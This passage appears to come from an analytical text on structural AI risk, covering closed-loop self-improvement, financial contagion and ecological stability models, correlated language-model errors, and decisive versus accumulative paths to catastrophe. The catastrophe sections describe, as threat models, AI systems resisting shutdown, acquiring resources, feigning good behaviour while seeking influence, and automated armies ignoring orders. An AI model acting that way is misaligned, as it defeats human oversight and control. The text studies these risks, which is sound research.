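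In September 2026, Narayanan identified one development that he thinks could break human control, which is AI systems improving themselves in a closed loop without people. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, and he considers this bottleneck essential for oversight. A closed loop would remove it, so he proposed regulating the loop rather than limiting computing power. OpenAI has likewise written that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this can be done safely.

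The four questions have mixed answers for a ban on closed loops. It is uncertain how much a company would gain by breaking the ban. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) reports a guess by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR relied on Anthropic's private data and the company's own measure of capability. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, also cited there, found that each further step of AI progress requires more resources, which would reduce the gain. If the gain is large, a company that obeyed the ban could fall behind within months.

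Verification is difficult because the loop would run inside a company. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity (how badly they predict text) had improved and proposed them as a measure of pace. Such figures might show that progress had slowed, but not whether people still take part in the research, which evaluators working inside the companies could check.

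The prospects for a ban are better on the last question. OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but their research doesn't yet depend on a closed loop, so they would lose less by giving it up now than later. As Collingridge would have predicted, the evidence about its dangers is also still thin.

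## Estimating how failures spread, with theory from finance and ecology

When ten lenders stop lending in the same week, any of three mechanisms may be involved. In contagion, one lender's failure causes another's, for example because the second had lent money to the first. In common exposure, a single cause, such as a fault in a shared model, affects all of them. In amplification, the lenders' reactions make the problem worse. Each lender hears of a problem and refuses new loans to be safe, more borrowers go bankrupt, and the lenders then have more reason to refuse. The analyst has to separate these mechanisms because they call for different data and remedies.

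| Mechanism | Data the analyst needs | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Who depends on whom and for how much, and how large a loss each can absorb | Larger reserves, or groups with few links between them |
| Common exposure | Which suppliers, models and data the actors share, and how often the shared part fails | Different suppliers and models, or a fallback |
| Amplification | What each actor does when conditions worsen, how quickly, and how many do the same | A pause, or actors that react differently |

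The timing of failures often shows which mechanism is at work. Contagion spreads from one actor to the next and does not reach those with no link to a failed one. Common exposure makes actors fail at about the same time, even lenders that have never dealt with each other. Amplification grows with the number of actors who react, and it can start from an event too small to hurt most of them directly. Real crises usually involve more than one mechanism.

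### How one bank's default reaches its creditors

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, and this absorbs its losses. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and assets worth 100, with 80 in mortgages and 20 in loans to other banks. If it has lent 5 to each of four banks, and one of them fails and repays nothing, the bank loses more than its capital. It fails too, and its own creditors take the next loss. If it had instead lent 2 to each of ten banks, it would survive one failure but not three.

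Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, used these proportions to simulate 1,000 banks with random links. They drew 1,000 networks for each average number of links, made one bank fail in each network, and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of the banks defaulted. Contagion was most common when banks had three or four borrowers on average, occurring in about 80% of those networks. For each average above eight, it occurred in at most five of the 1,000 networks, but every bank failed when it did.

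Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile. A bank with many borrowers loses little when one of them fails, so most failures stop there. But with more links, a bank that survives the first default is more likely to have also lent to another bank that then fails, so contagion can spread further once it starts. A long record of surviving shocks is therefore poor evidence of safety. In a later version of the paper, Gai and Kapadia (2010) applied this point to the fairly large shocks that banks withstood before the 2007 crisis.

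Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that contagion risk first rises and then falls as banks become more connected. They also found that the networks typical of real banking, where lending isn't random and the links are few and unevenly spread, are especially prone to contagion. To estimate the risk, an analyst therefore needs to know which banks have the links as well as the average number per bank.

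### Dense links and the size of the shock

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that the safest pattern of lending between banks depends on the size of the shock. In their model, all banks owe and lend the same total. Each bank must first pay outside claims such as deposits and wages, and can use any surplus to absorb losses on loans to other banks. A shock counts as large if it exceeds the sum of these surpluses across all the banks.

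Suppose ten banks owe one another large debts and each has a surplus of 2, which makes the threshold 20. The table shows how many banks fail when one takes a loss of 15 or 25.

| Pattern of lending | Loss of 15 | Loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to all the others | 1 | 10 |
| A ring, in which each bank lends only to the next | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each | 5 | 5 |

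With a loss of 15, the failed bank uses up its own surplus of 2 and passes on 13. When nine creditors share that, each loses about 1.4 and survives. With a loss of 25, each creditor loses about 2.6, more than its surplus, so all nine fail. In the ring, with a loss of 15, a single creditor bears the whole 13 and passes on 11, and so on until the eighth bank can absorb what remains.

The separate groups do worse than the fully linked banks after the smaller loss but better after the larger one, because half the banks have no claim on the bank that failed. Depositors and other outside creditors in the affected group bear more of the loss. To choose the best pattern, a supervisor must first decide which size of shock to prepare for.

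### Amplification in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for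 five seconds, and prices began to recover.

No chain of defaults drove the fall, and each program followed its instructions. The trigger is disputed. Some economists think the regulators gave the large sale too much weight, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day. To estimate how far such a fall could go, an analyst needs the rules traders use to respond to price and volume, but firms rarely publish them.

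### May's condition and what banking took from ecology

Many ecologists in the 1960s believed that ecosystems with more species and more links between them were more stable. Robert May tested this mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). He imagined species that would each return to their normal numbers after a small disturbance if they lived alone. He then linked them at random, so that each link could help or harm a species. Such a system is almost certain to be stable if

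*s* × √(*SC*) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is above 1, provided there are many species. Here *S* is the number of species, and *C* is the connectance, the share of possible links that exist. The typical strength of a link is *s*, measured against the speed at which a species recovers by itself, which May set at 1. The product *SC* is the average number of links per species. The square root appears because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

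With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, each species has about ten links, and the system stays stable up to an interaction strength of about 0.32. If connectance doubles to 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.22. Adding links can therefore make a system unstable even when every part is stable alone.

Real food webs are not random, and ecologists have since looked for structures that let complex ones persist, such as groups with few links between them. Nobody has measured the strength of links between AI systems in comparable units. An analyst can use May's result to challenge the assumption that more connections make a system safer, but can't use the formula to calculate the risk for a region's lenders.

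Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, worked with May to apply ecological ideas to finance. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Haldane and May (2011) acknowledge that today's ecosystems have survived a very long process of selection, whereas governments rescue banks that are too big to fail, so finance has often seen "survival of the fattest". In their simplified model, losses on loans shrink at each step because creditors share them, but losses from falling asset prices grow because each failing bank sells assets, which lowers the value of what the others hold. They thought the second effect was almost certainly more important.

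They also showed that banks can endanger the whole system when each spreads its risks. Suppose there are ten banks and ten kinds of asset, each with a 5% chance of collapsing. If each bank holds a different kind, each has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If every bank holds a tenth of each kind, their formula gives each bank about a one in 3.7 billion chance of failing. Each bank is then far safer, but because all ten hold the same assets, they always fail together, and a total collapse is about 2,800 times as likely as when each held one kind.

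Haldane and May recommended more capital for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, more variety among banks, and barriers between parts of the system. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that nobody should base policy on such models without rigorous statistical tests. He compared doing so to flying in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux thought that research on systemic risk had to take account of what was known about networks. Both points are reasonable, because a simple model can identify a mechanism without showing how often it will cause a crisis.

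### Early warnings and false alarms

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, just as a canoe close to its tipping angle takes longer to right itself after a small wave. Their fluctuations therefore tend to become larger, and each measurement more similar to the one before. Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed these changes as general warning signals in a 2009 review. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested them by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake and comparing it with a neighbouring lake where they added none. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

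In the lending case, an analyst could record how long each lender takes to replace a reviewer who leaves. If the average rises from two months to five, the region may be close to losing its supply of reviewers, or it may just have a general labour shortage. Fluctuations can also grow because the shocks have become larger. Some collapses come without warning because a single large shock causes them before recovery has slowed.

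Even a good signal produces many false alarms if tipping points are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 regions are close to one, and a test detects 80% of these but also gives an alarm in 10% of the others. It would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. That could justify a cheap response, such as a survey of lenders, but hardly an expensive one. The researchers in the lake experiment also had an advantage over supervisors because they knew which change they were causing.

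### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads to other parts before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff usually have time to fix a mistake in one department before it affects others. A nuclear power station has both properties. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling.

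Perrow warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity that causes such accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues reached a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which had very few serious accidents. They found constant training, overlapping checks, and authority that shifted in an emergency to whoever knew most. For example, even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

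Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. No accident had set off a nuclear explosion, which seems to support the optimists, but he found many close calls, some caused by the safeguards. In 1968, for example, a bomber monitoring an early-warning radar station in Greenland crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Decades without an accidental nuclear explosion don't refute Perrow, because he expected such accidents to be rare, so the dispute is hard to settle.

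In the lenders' case, the reviewers matter under both theories. While a lender employs them, they can take over when the model fails. Once they have gone, a fault stops lending immediately, so the system is more tightly coupled even though the model is the same. A lender could reduce this coupling by keeping a few reviewers who regularly decide real applications, since people who only watch a machine gradually lose the skill.

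### Ten lenders, one model

In the lending case, sharing a model leaves the expected number of failures at half a lender a year, but raises the chance that all ten fail together from about one in ten trillion to 5%. In one respect this is worse than Haldane and May's example, where holding the same assets at least made each bank safer individually. A lender that shares a model still has a 5% chance of failure.

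The figure for separate models is too optimistic if they have something in common. Ten vendors might rent computers from the same cloud company, or build on the same general-purpose model. To account for this, reliability engineers often estimate what share of failures has a common cause. If that share were a tenth, each lender would still have about a 5% chance of failure in a given year, but all ten would fail together in about 0.5% of years. That is some fifty billion times as often as if the failures were fully independent. An analyst should therefore put more effort into estimating the common share than into refining the 5% figure.

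A shared model can do harm without breaking down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own staff, the second firm judges the applicants independently, and its first choice is often still available.

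Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than human staff, that each of two competing firms does best to adopt, even though the two would hire better people on average if both used their own staff. This is a small multipolar trap. It arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the staff, and disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. The result also depends on the firms competing for the same few people, so it applies less directly to lenders, who can usually approve every good applicant.

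*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It bounds the total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. And because the bound is on total welfare, it doesn't rule out individual losses like the roofer's.

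### How similar the mistakes of language models are

Lenders that bought different models might still all refuse the roofer if the models made the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

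Later studies found similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means errors always move together. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

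In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Buying several models and taking a vote is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors.

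These figures need careful reading. Every model may give the same wrong answer because it is nearly right, and Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Similar errors are relevant to the roofer's identical refusals, but they don't mean that models will stop working on the same day. A simultaneous stop depends more on shared vendors and computers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms used one model, three quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, that share fell to about 20%, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people by independent lotteries. Some of the applicants excluded by the models may have been unsuitable for the job.

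When each firm could hire only one person and all firms shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage over those who could send only a few. But firms were less likely to hire the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similar errors. A supervisor who required lenders to use different models could therefore make their decisions worse if the alternatives were poor.

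### Exposures that no balance sheet records

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect AI to combine all three mechanisms. A flaw in a general-purpose model can reach every product built on it. Failures can also travel between systems, as when a power cut stops the internet and the outage causes further power cuts. And a model's output can change the facts it predicts, as when forecasts of house prices influence what buyers pay. Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act before they have complete information, because a late response to a spreading failure may achieve nothing. They compare this with closing borders at the start of a pandemic. Their argument is strongest for measures that are easy to reverse, because many early alarms may be false.

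Financial authorities have similar concerns. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. Neither body had found that AI had caused a systemic crisis.

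The main weakness of the comparison with banking is the lack of data on AI. When one bank lends to another, both record the amount in their accounts, yet Gai and Kapadia still complained that policymakers knew little about the true links between banks. No balance sheet records how much a firm depends on AI. A lender's accounts may show what it pays an AI vendor, but not how many of its decisions depend on the vendor's model or which other lenders use it.

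Losses from a faulty AI model also spread differently from losses from a failed bank. A failed bank's creditors divide one loss, so each loses less if there are more of them, but every user of a faulty model gets the whole fault, however many users there are. Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that dense links absorb small shocks is therefore no reason to expect that a shared model's faults will be absorbed.

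An analyst can build a rough substitute for the missing balance sheet by asking each lender:

- which model and version it uses, and what the vendor built it on
- whose computers it runs on
- what share of decisions it makes
- how many days the lender could work without it

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which would provide some of this information. The analyst can then suppose that one supplier fails and work out how many lenders would stop, and for how long.

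A supervisor can't tell from contracts whether different models refuse the same people, but could find out by running one set of past applications through all ten lenders' models and counting the applicants whom every model refuses. If each lender refused 60% of applicants independently, all ten would refuse only about 0.6% of them. A much higher figure would show that the refusals overlap more than they would by chance. Where records exist, the applicants' later repayments elsewhere would help to show how many of those refusals were mistakes.

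## Telling decisive from accumulative paths to catastrophe

Societies usually recover from failures that spread, such as banking crises and blackouts. They cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe results from a single abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

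Decisive and accumulative risks call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control to guard against decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency plans, much as for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A government that prepared for only one of these dangers, a runaway system or a slow decline, could miss the other.

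### The case for a decisive event

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, treats an existential catastrophe as a single event and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when added together. In 2020 he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". He did recognise gradual dangers, and elsewhere contrasted nuclear weapons, which could cause a sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which comes from the small choices of everyone in the world.

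The argument that a superintelligence could cause such an event is strongest when it relies on neither a malicious system nor a careless owner:

1. A system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal, because intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Good performance in training doesn't show that a system has the intended goal. Paul Christiano pointed out in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a system seeking influence would also perform well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.
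3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might turn it off.
4. Each gain makes the next one easier. More computing power, for example, lets the system find better ways to get still more.
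5. Once the system can outwit everyone who tries to stop it, people have no second chance.

This could begin while society is functioning well. The second step is the least certain, because it depends on how often training produces a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and the other steps only cover what such a system would do. Christiano was also unsure, noting that developers improve a system by small changes, so it might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to fake one. The last two steps also require the system to gain power faster than people or rival AI systems can respond.

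### How small disruptions could combine

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to compare the two paths, following a disturbance through four stages. For example, in an electricity grid, one power station fails (perturbation) and other stations have to carry its load (propagation). Some of them overload and shut down, which puts more load on the rest (cascade). Past a certain point, the whole grid loses power (transition).

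On the decisive path, a single superintelligence causes a perturbation that affects nearly every part of society and that nothing can counteract. On the accumulative path, perturbations come from several sources. Each affects only some parts of the economy, politics or the military, but their effects reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. These have all been getting worse for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems then disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their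 own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The table separates the evidence for each link from what the scenario adds to it. Most of the evidence comes from work that Kasirzadeh cites.

| Link | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI can produce convincing fakes, and no method detects all of them | Reasoned public debate becomes nearly impossible |
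| Insecurity | In 2022, researchers showed that drug-discovery software could help to design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX | Private labs with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens |
| Surveillance, trust and rights | Greece and Poland used spyware against opponents or activists, and a study in Uganda and Zimbabwe found that surveillance has chilling effects | Surveillance becomes normal in democracies too, and distrust hampers the response to a crisis |
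| Economy | AI can do some routine mental work, but early data showed no effect on overall employment | Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 disappear, and few new ones replace them |
| Trigger | Blackouts spread through grids in 2003, and AI agents broke into a company's live systems in 2026 | One attack cuts the power on three continents |
| Spread to markets, streets and armies | Automated trading has amplified a market crash | Each crisis worsens the next, and governments can't work together |
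| Unrecoverable collapse | None | Nobody manages to rebuild |

The accumulative hypothesis depends on connections between separate problems, but the evidence for those connections is much thinner than the evidence for the problems themselves. The scenario ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, which is less than the hypothesis claims. Kasirzadeh also argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario's trigger is a simultaneous blackout on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

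### A small model of resilience

To illustrate what the hypothesis requires, suppose society's resilience starts at 100. In each period, AI-related disruptions remove 5 points and repairs restore 3, so resilience falls by 2. A shock is fatal if it is at least as large as the remaining resilience.

At the start, a shock of 40 would leave 60 points. After 30 periods, only 40 points remain and the same shock is fatal. If repairs restored 5 points per period, resilience would stay at 100 and a shock of 40 would never be fatal. In general, a shock becomes fatal after

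(100 − shock) ÷ (loss − recovery)

periods, as long as the loss is larger than the recovery. With recovery of 4, a shock of 40 takes 60 periods to become fatal, and with recovery of 4.5 it takes 120. An analyst who knew the loss exactly, but could place recovery only somewhere between 3 and 5, could say no more than "at least 30 periods, and possibly never".

Recovery may also change as damage accumulates, because a society might have fewer resources for repairs, or might notice the damage and try harder to fix it.

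| How recovery works | Resilience after 5 periods | When a shock of 40 becomes fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 90 | After 30 periods |
| 3% of the resilience that remains | About 89 | After 22 periods |
| 3, plus 1 for every 20 points lost so far | About 91 | Never, because resilience levels off at 60 |
| Always 5 | 100 | Never |

After five periods, the first three societies look almost the same, although only one is safe from this shock. A few years of decline are therefore poor evidence of eventual collapse. The analyst has to find out how recovery changes as the damage grows.

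Kasirzadeh does not measure this. Her diagram of the accumulative path shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend, but its time axis has no units, and she leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work. The model also shows that a trigger may matter less than it seems. With recovery fixed at 3, resilience reaches zero after 50 periods without any shock.

### Slow failures with and without a collapse

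Several other arguments resemble the accumulative hypothesis but rest on different assumptions. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) objects that existential risk researchers paid too much attention to spectacular events. It treats risk as the product of hazard (such as an earthquake), vulnerability (such as weak buildings) and exposure (such as the number of those buildings near the fault line), so halving the vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard does. The paper makes an exception for hazards so large that even the most robust society could not survive them, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. The decisive hypothesis in effect puts superintelligence in that group.

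In their account, even a minor hazard can push a vulnerable society towards collapse, and the hazard needn't be AI. For example, unemployment, cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might leave countries so distrustful that they fail to cooperate against a pandemic.

In the first of the two failures Christiano's essay describes, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People correct such problems for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and have to be automated too. Most people really get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the end, human values are only one weak influence on the future.

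In the second path, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that is useful. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then probably sets off such a failure, and the influence-seeking systems are too sophisticated for people to remove afterwards. This path is accumulative until the trigger and decisive after it. Christiano adds a quieter version, in which generals give an order one day and find that the automated army ignores it.

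*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that needs neither a trigger nor AI systems that seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, a state that relies on income tax has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to do so, and citizens would find it harder to object effectively. People could lose nearly all influence while the economy and government kept running. Critch's Production Web scenario also begins with companies that need people less and less, but it ends in extinction.

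| Argument | Does it need a trigger? | Does it need misaligned AI? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive hypothesis | No separate one, because the system's own actions are the event | Yes, in the superintelligence version | Extinction or permanent loss of potential |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Yes | No | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Boring apocalypses | Usually, though a minor one may be enough | No | Collapse or extinction |
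| Christiano's first failure | No | Yes, but only in that systems pursue poor measures of what people want | People lose influence |
| Christiano's second failure | Probably | Yes | Sudden and lasting loss of control |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | People lose influence |

The resilience model applies only to arguments that predict collapse. A highly automated society might recover from blackouts faster than any before it and still give its citizens no say in how it is run. An analyst who measured only resilience would miss this harm.

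### Objections and replies

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that societies are now far more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but weak evidence that societies can't recover from them, since researchers developed vaccines within a year and global connections also spread the means of fighting the virus.

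She could reply better by citing Christiano's first failure. If people increasingly need AI to repair damage done by AI, and those repairs also target whatever is easy to measure, recovery could weaken just when society needs it most. This would match the second row of the resilience table. It is still a prediction, and an analyst would need evidence that repairs are getting worse.

Another objection is that accumulated harm can be grave without being existential. In the lending case, the region might permanently lose its skilled loan reviewers, but that would hardly end humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys possible definitions. One counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, including a worldwide dictatorship that lasts forever. Extreme disempowerment could qualify in the same way. But Greaves points out that if the definition depends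 on how things turn out, nobody can be certain in advance that an event is existential, because even a dictatorship that looks permanent might fall.

Her definitions, like Ord's, apply to events. A slow decline may contain no single event bad enough to qualify, so the analyst must either count the whole series as one event or accept that a society can lose its future without an existential catastrophe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason to count the series as one event. He guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and remarked that humanity can't take many 20% losses before nothing is left. If each loss removes a fifth of what remains, three leave about half and ten leave about a tenth. His figure is an average that includes both the chance of no failure and the chance of the worst failure, which he thought would destroy nearly everything.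 It illustrates how losses add up, but it isn't an estimate of the damage from a slow failure.

A defender of the decisive view can also say that the trigger is the real cause. In the model, the collapse after 30 periods requires both the decline and the shock, because the same shock at the start would have left 60 points, and without a shock society would still have 40. The analyst can compare what preventing each one would achieve. If shocks of 40 arrive every few years, preventing one only postpones the collapse, so the decline is the more useful target. If the shock is 100, it destroys even a society at full strength, and the decline makes no difference. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario lies somewhere between these two cases, and she gives no way to tell which it is closer to.

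Critics may also find the accumulative hypothesis too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh accepts that it is complex, but argues that this is a reason to monitor how harms interact and to build simulations. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't make the hypothesis likely. She also writes that there is no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive one. That doesn't show the two are equally plausible, which would require someone to measure the connections and the recovery rates.

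### What researchers thought in 2021

In their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that the cause was a single hostile superintelligence, one of Christiano's two failures, war, misuse, or something else. Respondents gave war and misuse a combined 26% and "other" 25%. That leaves about half for the superintelligence and Christiano's failures together, so the researchers did not agree on one main path.

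The survey can't show how many of them would have favoured the accumulative hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh published three years later. Some of the "other" answers were variations on the named scenarios, and the authors warned that the scenarios overlapped and that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". The percentages also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume that one had happened.

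The better-known estimates of that likelihood don't separate the paths. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent in a large survey of machine-learning researchers appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. That estimate leaves out futures in which people survive without influence. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next 100 years at about one in ten, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he did not say exactly which failures he counted.

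### Observations that would separate the paths

The most direct evidence for the accumulative path would be slower recovery from shocks of the same size, which ecologists use as a warning signal. Hospitals, for example, might take longer to recover from similar cyberattacks. One such trend could easily be a false alarm, so the analyst should look for it in several sectors and check whether AI contributes to it.

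The analyst should also check whether damage in one sector slows recovery in another, since the MISTER scenario depends on this. It would be useful to compare regions that suffer similar blackouts but differ in public trust in the authorities. If these regions restore order equally fast, distrust is probably less dangerous than Kasirzadeh assumes.

Evidence for the decisive path would come mostly from the AI systems. Signs include one system's growing lead over its rivals and over the people defending against it, access to many critical services at once, and attempts in tests to avoid shutdown or gather resources the task doesn't require. All of these signs could appear within months while hospitals still recovered from disruptions as quickly as ever, so a society's resilience is no evidence against this path.

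The test for gradual disempowerment is whether people can still change what institutions do. Officials could try to overturn a sample of automated decisions and record how often the outcome changes. A fall in the share of public revenue that comes from wages would be a weaker sign of disempowerment, because states can change their taxes for many reasons.

A period without major AI failures is hard to interpret. Christiano warns that a society that is good at stopping small AI failures may never see a medium-sized one before it faces one it can't survive. Drills can supply some of the missing evidence. For example, a supervisor could order the ten lenders to work without their shared model for a week.

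## Building and checking a model of a structural risk

A model of a structural risk is a simplified version of the situation, usually a set of equations, a computer program or a diagram. It lets an analyst run experiments that are impossible in the real world, such as rerunning the AI industry with fewer companies to see whether it becomes safer. Analysts use it mainly to find out which assumptions produce the harm and which interventions remove it. It seldom reliably predicts when the harm will occur, because small errors add up over time. In the earlier model of society's resilience, for example, uncertainty about one recovery rate could change the answer from 30 periods to never.

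### From a question to a test

1. Write the question as a comparison. "Would fewer developers make a disaster less likely?" is more useful than "How dangerous is the AI race?", because the analyst can change the number of developers and compare the results.
2. List the actors who make choices, and the people who may be harmed without having a choice, such as the roofer in the lending case.
3. Write down what each actor gains or loses by each choice. If the harm builds up gradually, write down the flows instead, such as how many loan reviewers the region trains and loses each year.
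4. Give each parameter (a number that the analyst has to supply) a plausible range, and record where it came from.
5. Change the parameters within their ranges, one at a time and then together, and note when the conclusion changes. This is called sensitivity analysis.
6. Compare the results with data that played no part in building the model.

Extra detail can make a model worse, because each added parameter may be related to the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that parameters often move together. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45, yet most current models treat all parameters as independent.

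### A race between development teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

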